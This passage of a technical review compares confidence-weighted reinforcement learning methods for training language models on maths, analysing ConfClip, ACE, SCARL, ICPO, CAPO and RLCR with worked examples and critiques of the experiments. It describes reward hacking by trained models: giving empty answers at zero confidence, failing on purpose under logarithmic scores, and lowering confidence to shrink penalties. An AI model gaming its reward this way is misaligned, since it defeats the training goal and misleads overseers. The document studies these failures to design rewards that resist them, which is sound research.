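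So LENS also makes hesitant wrong answers more likely. Feng and colleagues defend this as exploration, since moving probability away from a confident mistake lets the model try other answers. Zhang and colleagues similarly defend giving hesitant wrong answers a smaller penalty, even though they blame those answers for the collapse. Whether the result is useful exploration or collapse may depend largely on the size of the shift in probability. Over two runs on maths problems, LENS raised Llama's accuracy on the MATH test set from 54.1% to 56.6%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts from 72.7% to 75.3%. Training remained stable for more than 1,000 steps. Separate tests of the method's two parts found strong gains from the entirely wrong groups alone, which weakens the case for discarding them.

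### What ConfClip's experiments found

Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 base models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, for one pass over the MATH training problems. They tested the models on maths and on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering many subjects. Accuracies are in per cent:

| | 3B, GRPO | 3B, ConfClip | 7B, GRPO | 7B, ConfClip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 63.07 | 64.34 | 71.49 | 72.36 |
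| GSM8K | 78.39 | 79.23 | 82.26 | 85.22 |
| AIME 2024, average of 32 attempts | 1.77 | 5.21 | 6.25 | 6.53 |
| MMLU-Pro | 39.43 | 39.84 | 50.34 | 50.17 |

Most of the gains are around one point, and the paper gives no spread across repeated runs, so some of them could be chance. The larger gains don't follow a consistent pattern. The smaller model's score on AIME nearly tripled while the larger model's hardly changed, but the larger model gained more on GSM8K. Combining ConfClip with the GRPO variant GSPO raised the larger model's accuracy on MATH from 71.94% to 72.73% and its average on AIME from 4.27% to 5.41%. However, the share of AIME problems it solved at least once fell from 23.33% to 16.67%, or from seven problems to five.

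Later in training, ConfClip also produced shorter and more accurate responses than GRPO. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to less overthinking, because models tend to be less confident in the tokens where they reason than in the rest of a response, so a correct answer with less reasoning tends to receive a higher reward.

The evidence for the clip is much stronger than for the confidence weight. Without the clip, the GSPO version collapsed within a few steps and produced only wrong answers. Its final confidence was several orders of magnitude lower than with the clip, as one would expect if the policy had learned to reduce its penalty by lowering its confidence. With the clip, final confidence was close to that of plain GSPO.

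### What ConSteer-RL's experiments found

Miao and colleagues trained three models on about 17,000 maths problems and tested them on seven benchmarks. Average accuracy rose from 36.2% with GRPO to 40.2% with ConSteer-RL for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 42.4% to 45.0% for Qwen3-4B, and from 46.4% to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B.

The biggest of these gains depends on very few problems. The paper describes its AIME and AMC scores as averages over 32 attempts, but every AIME score for Qwen2.5-Math-7B in the main results is a whole number of problems out of 30, and every AMC score is a whole number out of 40. They look like scores from a single attempt. If so, solving seven more problems accounts for about three quarters of the four-point gain.

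The gains also depend heavily on the constant T. These are the differences from GRPO in average accuracy, in percentage points:

| | T = 1.0 | T = 0.8 | T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +1.3 | +4.0 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.7 | +0.8 | +2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.1 | −1.3 | +2.3 |

The headline figures use the best T for each model, chosen on the same benchmarks used to report the results. Averaged over all nine combinations of model and T, the gain is about one point, and for Qwen3-8B two of the three values of T did worse than GRPO. Miao and colleagues argue that the Qwen3 models need a lower T because their confidences cluster near 1. This is reasonable, but a fair test would choose T on separate problems.

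The choice of tokens had a more consistent effect. For both Qwen3 models, averaging over the whole response did best, followed by the last K tokens and then the boxed answer. For Qwen3-4B the averages were 43.1%, 42.3% and 41.3%. Averaging over the whole response also had a small advantage for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, though that result alone could have been noise. The ablations did not vary α, β or λ, so they don't show whether penalising confident errors more heavily than rewarding confident successes would help.

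The comparison is complicated because it is unclear from the paper whether the GRPO baseline also used dynamic sampling. A separate experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B avoids this problem by adding the confidence term to DAPO, which already includes dynamic sampling. Average accuracy on AIME and AMC rose from 28.7% to 31.9%. Adding the term to GSPO and to SAPO, another GRPO variant, raised the average by 2.5 and 2.1 points respectively. These results are the best evidence that the confidence term itself improves accuracy. However, it is hard to see how weights that usually differ by a few per cent could have so large an effect, and repeated runs would make the evidence more convincing.

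Neither paper reports ECE, a Brier score or AUROC. ConfClip compares final confidence between training methods but does not check it against correctness, and ConSteer-RL's plots show only how spread out the confidence values are. Both methods penalise confident errors during training, but nobody has yet shown that the trained models make fewer of them.

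## Using confidence to weight the advantage

Confidence can also scale the advantage directly, after GRPO has normalised the rewards. Most methods of this kind penalise confident errors more than hesitant ones. They differ in how they treat correct answers, with some giving more credit to confident ones and others to hesitant ones.

The argument for penalising confident errors more heavily is fairly strong. Plain GRPO corrects a likely error often because the policy samples it often. But each correction is weak, because the update to a token shrinks as its probability approaches 1. The larger weight partly compensates for this.

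### ACE and errors that training has made more likely

ACE (Asymmetric Confidence-aware Error Penalty), which Xu and colleagues introduced in February 2026, changes only the advantages of wrong responses. It uses the log-ratio c described earlier, which compares a response's probability under the current policy with its probability under a reference model. The usual advantage A becomes

A · (1 + α · Softplus(c)), where Softplus(c) = log(1 + eᶜ)

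Softplus is close to zero when c is very negative and close to c when c is large. With α = 1, the default setting, the penalties grow like this:

| c | Probability compared with the reference model | Softplus(c) | Penalty multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 times as high | 2.13 | 3.13 |
| 0 | the same | 0.69 | 1.69 |
| −3 | a twentieth | 0.05 | 1.05 |

Xu and colleagues call these overconfident, exploratory and self-correcting errors. They argue that training has accidentally reinforced overconfident errors, and that these errors take up probability the model could use for other approaches. Errors with c at −3 or below must be rare, because the policy generates the responses and at most 5% of its responses can be that much less likely under the policy than under the reference model.

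In the experiments, however, c is divided by the number of tokens, which removes most of the variation in the table. A c of 2 then means that the average token has become 7.4 times as likely, which is impossible if the reference model already gave the response's tokens a fairly high probability. If their geometric mean probability was 0.8, for example, the policy can raise it to 1 at most, so c can't exceed 0.22 and the penalty is multiplied by at most 1.81. The penalty for an error whose probability hasn't changed is multiplied by 1.69, so ACE probably increases most penalties by around 70%, with small differences between confident and hesitant errors.

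The theory in the paper concerns the undivided c. Theorem 1 compares ACE's extra update with the gradient of a regulariser, which is a term that discourages some behaviour during training. Here the term is the sum of π(y) · Softplus(c) over wrong responses, multiplied by the size of the usual penalty. ACE treats c as a constant, so it leaves out part of this gradient, and applies 64% of the full push at c = 1 and 76% at c = 3. The theorem also treats the size of the usual penalty as fixed, although it depends on the policy's success rate. On the same assumption, ACE does follow the exact gradient of a slightly different regulariser. If r is the reference model's probability for a response, Softplus(c) equals log(1 + π/r), and integrating this with respect to π gives

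Σ [ (π + r) · log(1 + π/r) − π ], over wrong responses

So the central idea of the theorem is right: ACE acts like a regulariser that applies only to errors.

Theorem 2 is less sound. It states that a small α improves the update's signal-to-noise ratio if overconfident errors have larger gradients in the average direction and the gradients are already noisy. The last step of the proof covers only a special case with a normal distribution. Suppose the gradient's component in the average direction is 1 for 90% of errors and 11 for the overconfident 10%. The mean is 2 and the variance is 9, so the squared mean divided by the variance is 0.44. Giving the overconfident errors 10% more weight lowers this ratio to 0.40, because a few large gradients were already causing most of the noise.

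Xu and colleagues tested ACE on three models, training each version five times. They measured Pass@k, the percentage of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. On MATH-500 the averages were:

| | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with ACE | DAPO | DAPO with ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Pass@1 | 63.0 | 73.4 | 74.2 | 74.5 | 75.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Pass@32 | 93.5 | 91.3 | 94.3 | 94.6 | 96.1 |
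| Qwen3-8B-Base, Pass@1 | 60.2 | 69.4 | 70.1 | 70.8 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, Pass@32 | 90.6 | 88.6 | 91.1 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Pass@1 | 48.1 | 52.9 | 54.1 | 54.3 | 55.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Pass@32 | 84.8 | 79.3 | 81.5 | 80.4 | 82.1 |

GRPO made models more likely to solve a problem in one attempt (Pass@1) but less likely to solve it at least once in 32 attempts (Pass@32). ACE made up for the loss in Pass@32 in the two Qwen models but for less than half of it in Llama. ACE's gains over GRPO are larger than the reported uncertainty for Pass@32 but not for Pass@1. On AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, ACE raised GRPO's Pass@32 from 33.7% to 36.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 29.8% to 32.4% for Qwen3-8B-Base. Llama improved from 7.0% to 8.2%, still below the 10.8% it had before training. Whether ACE expands what a model can solve therefore depends on the model.

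One ablation helps to separate the effect of confidence from that of the general increase in penalties. Xu and colleagues replaced Softplus with a function that is zero whenever c is negative, so that only errors that had become more likely got a larger penalty. With this change, Pass@32 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B was 93.1%, compared with 91.3% for GRPO and 94.3% for ordinary ACE. Confidence may therefore account for more than half of the gain, and the general increase for the rest. Multiplying every penalty by 1.7 would be a clearer test, but the ablations don't include it. In the ablations that varied α, Pass@32 peaked at α = 1 and fell to 92.0% at α = 5, where Pass@1 also dropped below GRPO's.

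As intended, ACE also produced fewer wrong responses with a positive c than GRPO at every checkpoint, and the average c of those responses was lower. This is evidence about changes from the reference model, not about calibration, which the paper doesn't measure.

### The dispute over hesitant correct answers

ACE avoids the dispute by not reweighting correct answers. ConfClip gives more credit to confident correct answers, on the grounds that a hesitant one may be luck. In an EMNLP 2025 paper, He and colleagues (not the group that studied sharpening) presented a reward model that penalises correct responses with low confidence. ConfClip and this reward model are both based on the premises that checking the final answer can't reveal whether the reasoning was sound, and that low confidence is a sign that it wasn't.

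Some researchers give more weight to correct answers the model gave with low confidence, because they see these as something the model has only begun to learn. Reinforcing confident correct answers achieves little, since the model already produces them reliably. It also concentrates probability on a few solutions, which makes the model less likely to solve other problems by less common methods.

Two correct responses can have the same low confidence even though one is a lucky guess and the other is a valid proof by a method the model rarely uses. A weight that depends only on token probabilities and correctness will be the same for both, so it will be wrong for one of them. Whether giving low-confidence correct responses extra credit helps overall depends partly on how common each kind is.

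That in turn depends on how easy the answers are to guess. Suppose 10% of a model's hesitant attempts use sound reasoning and always succeed, while the rest succeed only by luck, with probability g. The proportion of hesitant successes with sound reasoning is then 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9g):

| Type of question | g | Hesitant successes with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1/2 | 18% |
| Four options | 1/4 | 31% |
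| Twenty plausible answers | 1/20 | 69% |
| Any whole number from 0 to 999 | 1/1,000 | 99% |

On multiple-choice questions, giving extra reward to correct answers with low confidence would mostly reward guesses. On AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, it would mostly reward sound reasoning, though probably not 99% of the time, because bad reasoning can reach the right answer more often than a random guess would. The view that this extra reward favours guessing and the view that it favours sound reasoning could therefore both be right, but for different kinds of questions.

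### SCARL

SCARL, which Ke and colleagues published in October 2026, gives hesitant successes more credit. It calculates a weight for each response in four steps:

1. Add up the log-probabilities of the tokens to get the confidence cᵢ of each response.
2. Divide each cᵢ by τ times the standard deviation of the confidences in the group, where τ is a temperature. Exponentiate the results and divide by their total, so that each response has a share pᵢ and the shares add up to 1.
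3. Calculate how far the share is from the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. This alignment gap is 1 − pᵢ for a correct response and pᵢ for a wrong one.
4. Divide each gap by the average gap among responses with the same outcome, and use the result to multiply the advantage.

The last step makes the weights average 1 among correct responses and 1 among wrong ones, so confidence redistributes the credit and the penalties without changing their totals. Every weight is positive, and if all the correct responses have the same confidence, each has a weight of 1.

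The published settings are groups of eight and τ = 5. Take a group with four correct and four wrong responses, and suppose that two of each are one standard deviation above the group's average confidence and two are one below. The weights are:

| | Share pᵢ | Gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, confident | 0.150 | 0.850 | 0.97 |
| Correct, hesitant | 0.100 | 0.900 | 1.03 |
| Wrong, confident | 0.150 | 0.150 | 1.20 |
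| Wrong, hesitant | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.80 |

One standard deviation of confidence changes an error's weight by about 20% but a success's weight by only about 3%. This is because the average share in a group of eight is 1/8, so a given change in the share is large compared with an error's gap of about 1/8 and small compared with a success's gap of about 7/8. Even the most hesitant success possible in such a group gets only about 6% extra credit.

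This is hard to reconcile with Ke and colleagues' argument that the method makes correct responses converge on the same confidence and so keeps the model's solutions varied. In the earlier example, the policy gives a probability of 0.5 to one correct response, 0.2 to another and 0.3 to a wrong one. Under plain GRPO (without the division), the logits of the two correct responses rise by 0.150 and 0.060. With weights of 0.97 and 1.03, they rise by about 0.147 and 0.062, so the gap between them still widens, only slightly more slowly. To stop this, the weight would have to be inversely proportional to the probability.

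SCARL also gives no extra credit to a rare valid proof that is the only correct response in its group, because the proof's weight is then exactly 1. GRPO already gives such a proof a large advantage (2.65 in a group of eight). SCARL therefore mainly redistributes penalties among errors, and its results provide little evidence about how to treat correct responses in which the model has low confidence.

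One of the paper's own ablations points the same way. Ke and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GSPO, changing one part of SCARL at a time, and averaged Pass@32 over five maths benchmarks:

| Version | Average Pass@32 | Change from plain GSPO |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GSPO | 56.4 | |
| SCARL | 57.1 | +0.7 |
| Gap of 1 − pᵢ for every response, right or wrong | 56.6 | +0.2 |
| Average log-probability per token instead of the sum | 55.3 | −1.1 |
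| No normalisation by outcome | 47.0 | −9.4 |
| τ = 2 | 56.2 | −0.2 |
| τ = 10 | 54.7 | −1.7 |

When the gap is 1 − pᵢ for every response, only the weights of incorrect responses differ from those in SCARL, and most of the small gain disappears. Ke and colleagues conclude that confidence is useful only when compared with the outcome. A narrower reading is that any benefit comes from penalising confident errors.

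The loss of 9.4 points is by far the largest effect in the table. Without step 4, the weights are around 7/8 for correct responses and 1/8 for wrong ones, so training nearly stops penalising errors. The model was barely better than before training, when it scored 46.6. This also matters for ACE, which makes all penalties larger. If the balance between credit and penalties can change Pass@32 this much, a fair test of a confidence weight has to keep that balance fixed, as SCARL does.

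A higher temperature brings all the weights closer to 1, so SCARL should behave more like plain GSPO. At τ = 10, one standard deviation changes an error's weight by only about 10%, yet the score fell by 1.7 points. It would be odd if a 10% adjustment lowered the score when a 20% adjustment raised it. Random variation between training runs is a more likely explanation, and if it can lower the score by 1.7 points, it could also raise it by 0.7.

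The test across different models and algorithms is stronger evidence. Ke and colleagues kept τ at 5 and added SCARL to four algorithms on four models. The changes in average Pass@32 were:

| | GRPO | DAPO | GSPO | SAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | +1.4 | +2.4 | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | +1.8 | +2.2 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +1.2 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Hunyuan-1.8B-Pretrain | +0.8 | +1.5 | +0.1 | −0.2 |

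SCARL improved 14 of the 16 settings, and the average gain across all 16 was one point. If SCARL made no difference and the runs were independent, scores would rise in 14 or more settings about 0.2% of the time. The main result, an increase from 67.1% to 69.5% over DAPO on Qwen3-4B-Base, is the largest improvement. These results call for some caution because the researchers chose each run's best checkpoint by its score on the test benchmarks, and chose τ using one of the 16 settings. On the 4-billion-parameter model, SCARL raised Pass@32 on AIME 2024 with all four algorithms but lowered it on AIME 2025 with three of them.

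Ke and colleagues attribute these gains to exploration, because SCARL kept the policy's entropy (the randomness of its choices) higher. On the 4-billion-parameter model, adding SCARL raised entropy near the end of training from 0.50 to 1.02 with DAPO and from 0.07 to 0.73 with SAPO, but only from 0.035 to 0.050 with GRPO. The gains in Pass@32 don't follow the same pattern. GRPO gained 1.4 points with hardly any extra entropy, while SAPO gained 1.1 points with a more than tenfold increase.

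They also used Cohen's d to measure how well confidence separated right from wrong responses during training. Cohen's d is the difference between the two groups' average confidence, divided by the typical spread within each group. It rose from 0.65 to 1.06 with DAPO on the same model. If confidence were normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, this would correspond to an AUROC rising from about 0.68 to 0.77.

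Because SCARL adds up log-probabilities, the shorter of two otherwise similar wrong answers gets the larger penalty. This could make wrong answers longer, which would itself lower their summed log-probability and raise Cohen's d. Ke and colleagues use the sum deliberately, arguing that differences in length between answers to the same prompt reflect the model's choices. Repeating the experiment with length in place of confidence would show how much of SCARL's effect comes from length alone.

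### ICPO

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ICPO*, also favour hesitant successes, but they add a bonus to the reward instead of weighting the advantage. The bonus comes from comparing each response with the more confident ones in its group. If ℓ is the log-probability normalised for length, response k has the score

Sₖ = δ · Σ (ℓⱼ / ℓₖ) − δ · ℓₘₐₓ

where the sum runs over the responses j that are more confident than k, ℓₘₐₓ belongs to the most confident response, and δ is a constant. Each ratio is between 0 and 1 because both logarithms are negative. A response scores well if several others are more confident but not by much. If its confidence is extremely low, the ratios are close to zero and so is its score, which is meant to avoid rewarding noise.

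The final reward is

R + ω · min(S, |R| / τ)

where R is the verifier's reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong one in the right format. With τ = 2, the bonus is at most 0.5 for a correct answer and 0.05 for a wrong one. The paper works through a real group of five, with δ = 0.4 and ω = 1:

| Outcome | Confidence | Score | Final reward | GRPO advantage | ICPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
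| Correct | 0.67 | 0.414 | 1.414 | +1.22 | +1.27 |
| Correct | 0.81 | 0.363 | 1.363 | +1.22 | +1.18 |
| Wrong | 0.56 | 0.574 | 0.150 | −0.82 | −0.80 |
| Wrong | 0.87 | 0.168 | 0.150 | −0.82 | −0.80 |
| Wrong | 0.95 | 0.020 | 0.120 | −0.82 | −0.85 |

(The paper gives −0.90 for the last advantage, but the five must add up to zero.) The hesitant success gets about 7% more credit than the confident one, and the most confident error gets a penalty about 6% larger than the other errors. In a second example, a correct response with a confidence of 0.09 has a score of 0.16, less than the 0.21 of a correct response with a confidence of 0.87. This would reduce the extra credit for the lucky guess, but also for a sufficiently unusual proof.

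The second example also shows a flaw in the score. Two responses have almost identical log-probabilities, −0.286 and −0.287, but their scores are 0.32 and 0.72. The slightly less confident response has one more competitor, and a competitor with nearly the same confidence adds almost the full δ of 0.4. Both responses were wrong, so the cap removed the difference. If both had been correct, they would have received different bonuses, 0.32 and 0.50, for no good reason.

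ICPO trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 78,000 questions from subjects other than maths. Average accuracy on four general benchmarks rose from 54.7% with GRPO to 57.2%, and on three maths benchmarks from 49.7% to 51.9%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.7 and 2.4 points. The smaller Gemma 2 gained 1.4 points on the general benchmarks and nothing on maths. Keeping ω constant gave 55.4% and 49.5%, little different from GRPO, while raising it gradually at first and lowering it later gave the best results.

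As with ConfClip, the bonus can reinforce wrong answers when the whole group is wrong. If all five responses in the example had been wrong, four of them would have had an advantage of +0.5.

Wang and colleagues treated this extra signal as an advantage and tested it on prompts for which the model's responses had earlier been all correct or all incorrect. Accuracy on MATH-500, which was 51.0% before training, rose to 56.2% with GRPO and 68.5% with ICPO. This large gain can't show that favouring hesitant responses is the right approach, because Intuitor, which rewards high confidence instead, also improved a smaller Qwen2.5 model on the same benchmark.

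ICPO also held up better than GRPO when the researchers added noise to 40% of the rewards. However, the noise was mild. It moved each affected reward up or down by 0.3, so a wrong answer still scored at most 0.4 and a right one at least 0.7. The researchers acknowledge that if the rewards are completely wrong, the method will treat wrong answers as undervalued good ones and reinforce them.

### CAPO

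Wang and colleagues, who analysed GRPO as a ranking objective, also developed CAPO, a method designed to rank correct responses above wrong ones. GRPO implicitly uses a linear loss, which can improve without improving the ranking. CAPO replaces it with the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−t/τ)), where t is the average log-probability of a correct response minus that of a wrong one. This loss is consistent with AUC. When each response is definitely right or wrong, AUC falls short of its best value by at most 1.44 times the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum, according to a bound from the ranking literature. Like the result for GRPO, this guarantee holds only for a fixed set of responses.

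Differentiating the loss gives an advantage that compares each response with every response of the opposite outcome. If confidence is the geometric mean of the token probabilities and τ is 1, a pair with a correct response at confidence a and a wrong one at confidence b contributes

b / (a + b)

to the correct response's advantage, and the same amount with a minus sign to the wrong one's. In the standard group of four, the hesitant success B has an advantage of 0.9/1.5 + 0.6/1.2 = 1.1, while the confident success A has 0.6/1.5 + 0.9/1.8 = 0.9. The confident error C has −1.1 and the hesitant error D has −0.9. A group with only one kind of outcome has no pairs, so its advantages are all zero. CAPO therefore never reinforces the hesitant answers in an entirely wrong group.

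A lower τ makes the weights more extreme. At τ = 0.1, the advantages of A and B are 0.52 and 1.48, and the pair A and D, already in the right order, contributes only 0.017. Giving such pairs little weight suits the aim of improving the ranking, but it may slow learning on accuracy. A model could rank its right answers well above its wrong ones and still produce both equally often. CAPO would then do little to make the wrong ones rarer.

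CAPO combines these weights with a mask that discards responses likely to mislead training. The mask removes correct responses to which the reference model gives a high perplexity, because they are probably lucky guesses, and wrong responses with a low perplexity, because they may be good reasoning spoiled by a small error. The thresholds are roughly the upper and lower quartiles of the reference model's perplexity.

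The mask partly counteracts the weights. The pairwise formula gives the most credit to correct responses with low confidence, but the mask gives none to those that are least likely under the reference model. The formula also penalises confident errors most, but the mask exempts some of them because they are likely under the reference model. CAPO thus favours moderately low confidence over extremely low confidence, much as ICPO does. This is a reasonable compromise, but a rare valid proof is also unlikely under the reference model, so the mask would probably discard it along with lucky guesses.

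Wang and colleagues tested CAPO on two Qwen2.5-Math models and six maths benchmarks. For the model with 1.5 billion parameters, they report calibration gains of up to 15%, measured by AUC, with accuracy equal to or better than GRPO's. Using the confidences to choose among several sampled answers improved accuracy by up to 5%. When the model could abstain at low confidence, CAPO also gave a better trade-off between precision and the number of questions answered. These results are direct evidence that the model's confidence became more useful, which is missing for ACE and ICPO. CAPO doesn't aim for absolute calibration, for which Wang and colleagues consider perplexity unsuitable.

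### A bias towards hesitant responses

Giving hesitant successes more credit has a side effect, which can be seen by applying the methods to the standard group of four. The calculation uses τ = 5 for SCARL, τ = 1 for CAPO and the worked example's settings for ICPO, and assumes all four responses are the same length.

| Response | GRPO | ConfClip without the clip | SCARL | ICPO | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
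| A, correct, 0.9 | +1 | +1.18 | +0.93 | +0.83 | +0.90 |
| B, correct, 0.6 | +1 | +0.78 | +1.07 | +1.16 | +1.10 |
| C, wrong, 0.9 | −1 | −1.18 | −1.20 | −1.00 | −1.10 |
| D, wrong, 0.6 | −1 | −0.78 | −0.80 | −0.98 | −0.90 |
| Both confident responses, A + C | 0 | 0 | −0.26 | −0.18 | −0.20 |
| Both hesitant responses, B + D | 0 | 0 | +0.26 | +0.18 | +0.20 |

Confident and hesitant responses in this group are each right half the time. Under GRPO and ConfClip, the credit and penalties cancel out at each level of confidence. SCARL, ICPO and CAPO instead favour hesitant responses, which gain more when they are right than they lose when they are wrong. This bias comes from combining extra credit for hesitant successes with extra penalties for confident errors, and it probably explains some of the extra entropy that Ke and colleagues measured.

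Lowering the confidence helps here because the model is overconfident. But SCARL and CAPO would produce the same advantages if the confidences were 0.3 and 0.2 instead of 0.9 and 0.6, even though the model would then be underconfident. Neither method has a target at which it would stop lowering the confidence.

*Reward-Confidence Correction* adjusts the baseline instead of the weights, using the covariance between reward and confidence, which is positive when the model tends to be more confident in its right answers. Such a term appears when the average reward is weighted by confidence, since the result equals the ordinary average plus the covariance divided by the average confidence. In the group of four the covariance is zero, so this baseline would be the same as GRPO's. If both correct responses had a confidence of 0.9 and both wrong ones 0.6, with rewards of 1 and 0, it would rise from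 0.5 to 0.6. Every correct response would then get slightly less credit and every wrong one a slightly larger penalty. Because the whole group shares the baseline, it can't favour hesitant correct responses over confident ones, or the reverse.

None of the experiments settles that dispute. ConfClip and SCARL treat correct answers in opposite ways, and both typically report gains of about one point. A direct test would keep the penalties for errors fixed and vary only whether confident or hesitant correct answers get the extra credit, using both questions that are easy to guess and questions that are hard to guess.

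## Adding a scoring rule to the reward

SCARL and CAPO would go on lowering a model's confidence even if it were already underconfident. A scoring rule avoids this by giving the confidence a value to aim for. The best-known example is RLCR, the method of Damani and colleagues, which subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence from a correctness reward of 1 or 0. In the standard group of four, half the responses are correct, so a model that can't tell which ones should state a confidence of 0.5. RLCR's advantages pull towards that value from either side:

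| Response | Advantage with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 | Advantage with confidences of 0.3 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, correct, higher confidence | +0.825 | +0.325 |
| B, correct, lower confidence | +0.675 | +0.175 |
| C, wrong, higher confidence | −0.975 | −0.275 |
| D, wrong, lower confidence | −0.525 | −0.225 |
| Both higher-confidence responses, A + C | −0.15 | +0.05 |
| Both lower-confidence responses, B + D | +0.15 | −0.05 |

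When both confidences are above 0.5, the update favours the lower one, and when both are below 0.5, it favours the higher one. (Each advantage here is the reward minus the group's average. Damani and colleagues leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can reverse this kind of incentive, as Bereket and Leskovec found.)

### Why honesty pays

As noted earlier, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so honesty gets the best average score. If an answer is right with probability p and the model states a confidence of q, the expected penalty is

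p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

This is smallest when q equals p.

The logarithmic score is ln q if the answer is right and ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. As q rises, its expected value changes at the rate (p − q) / (q(1 − q)). This rate is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above it, so the expected score is highest at q = p and the logarithmic score is proper too. It penalises bad forecasts more heavily than the Brier score does. Compared with claiming the true probability of 0.7, claiming 0.99 lowers the expected score by 0.08 under the Brier rule and 0.78 under the logarithmic rule, whose penalty grows without limit as the claim approaches certainty.

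*Rewarding Doubt* trains models to state their confidence in answers to factual questions, with the logarithmic score as the reward. A policy that maximised this reward would be perfectly calibrated. But rewarding calibration alone does not train a model to answer correctly. The model can get the highest possible score, 0, by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

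Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for correctness and continued training it with the Brier score as its only reward. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its calibration was perfect and its accuracy was zero. When they applied the same reward only to the uncertainty analysis and confidence tokens, as *Rewarding Doubt* had done to protect accuracy, the model kept an accuracy of 62.0% and had an ECE of 0.08.

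### Why RLCR also rewards better answers

RLCR's expected reward, as shown earlier, is p² − (q − p)², so a model that reports q = p earns p² on average. Because p² rises with p, the model can't increase its expected reward by choosing an answer that is less likely to be right.

The square has two side effects. First, it weakens the incentive to improve on hard questions. Raising the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. A plain correctness reward would add 0.1 in both cases. Second, RLCR rewards a model for telling its good answers from its bad ones. Suppose half of its answers have a 90% chance of being right and the other half have a 10% chance. Stating a confidence of 0.5 every time earns an average reward of 0.25, while stating 0.9 and 0.1 where they apply earns 0.41.

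One might expect any proper scoring rule to work as well as the Brier score, but the logarithmic score doesn't. Nor does the Brier score if its penalty is doubled. These are the average rewards for honest answers, each including the correctness reward of 1 or 0:

| Chance of being right | RLCR | Logarithmic score | Doubled Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.23 | −0.08 |
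| 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.31 | −0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the logarithmic score, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns an average reward of −0.19, while nonsense given with a confidence of 0 earns 0. The model therefore does better by failing on purpose when its chance of success is below about 65%. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. With the doubled Brier penalty, the threshold is 50%.

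A bounded proper scoring rule gives both incentives only if the correctness reward is large enough. Damani and colleagues claim that any such rule would work, but their proof requires the reward to be at least as large as the most by which the penalty for a right answer can exceed the penalty for a wrong one at the same confidence q. For the Brier score this difference is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which is at most 1, so a correctness reward of 1 is just enough. The doubled penalty is also bounded, but it would need a correctness reward of 2. No finite reward is enough for the logarithmic score.

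They tested the prediction on an artificial task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, but it could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. With RLCR's Brier reward, the model was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. With the logarithmic score, it almost always gave the invalid answer, so its accuracy was 0, but its ECE was also 0, which is better than with the Brier reward.

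On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic version didn't collapse. Its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR. This left open whether hacking happens outside tasks designed to provoke it.

### Rewards that can't be hacked

The test that linear rewards failed covers the first two properties below. Tan and colleagues call a pair of rewards, f(q) for a right answer and g(q) for a wrong one, non-hackable if it also has the third:

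1. A right answer never earns less when the confidence is higher, and a wrong answer never earns more.
2. Stating the true probability gives the highest expected reward.
3. The expected reward of an honest model never falls as its chance of being right rises.

(This is the weak version. In the strict version, f and the honest reward must always rise, g must always fall, and the honest report must be the only best one.) The logarithmic score with a correctness reward of 1 violates only the third property.

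A pair with the first two properties also has the third if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when confidence is close to 0. The honest reward is p·f(p) + (1 − p)·g(p), and its slope is f(p) − g(p) because the other terms cancel when honesty is optimal. This difference never decreases as confidence rises, so it is enough to check it near 0. RLCR only just passes, since right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence, and any heavier Brier penalty would fail.

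Tan and colleagues construct such pairs by building on a quiz from earlier work by Adam Kalai and colleagues. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold. Answering is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of being right is at least t. With a threshold of 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a model needs to be right three times out of four to break even.

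Now imagine that the model takes this quiz at every threshold at once, and that stating a confidence of q means answering at every threshold below q and abstaining at the rest. If w(t) is the weight given to threshold t, the total rewards are

f(q) = ∫ w(t) dt and g(q) = −∫ w(t) · t/(1 − t) dt, both from 0 to q

Any continuous weight that is never negative and has a finite total up to each q gives a non-hackable pair. Every other non-hackable pair comes from adding a constant to f and another to g in one of these pairs, where the constant added to f is at least as large as the one added to g. A weight of 2(1 − t) gives RLCR's rewards, 1 − (1 − q)² and −q². A weight of 1 at every threshold gives q and q + ln(1 − q). This is the pair from the discussion of linear rewards, and Tan and colleagues call it the Brier-log hybrid.

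### Where hacking appeared

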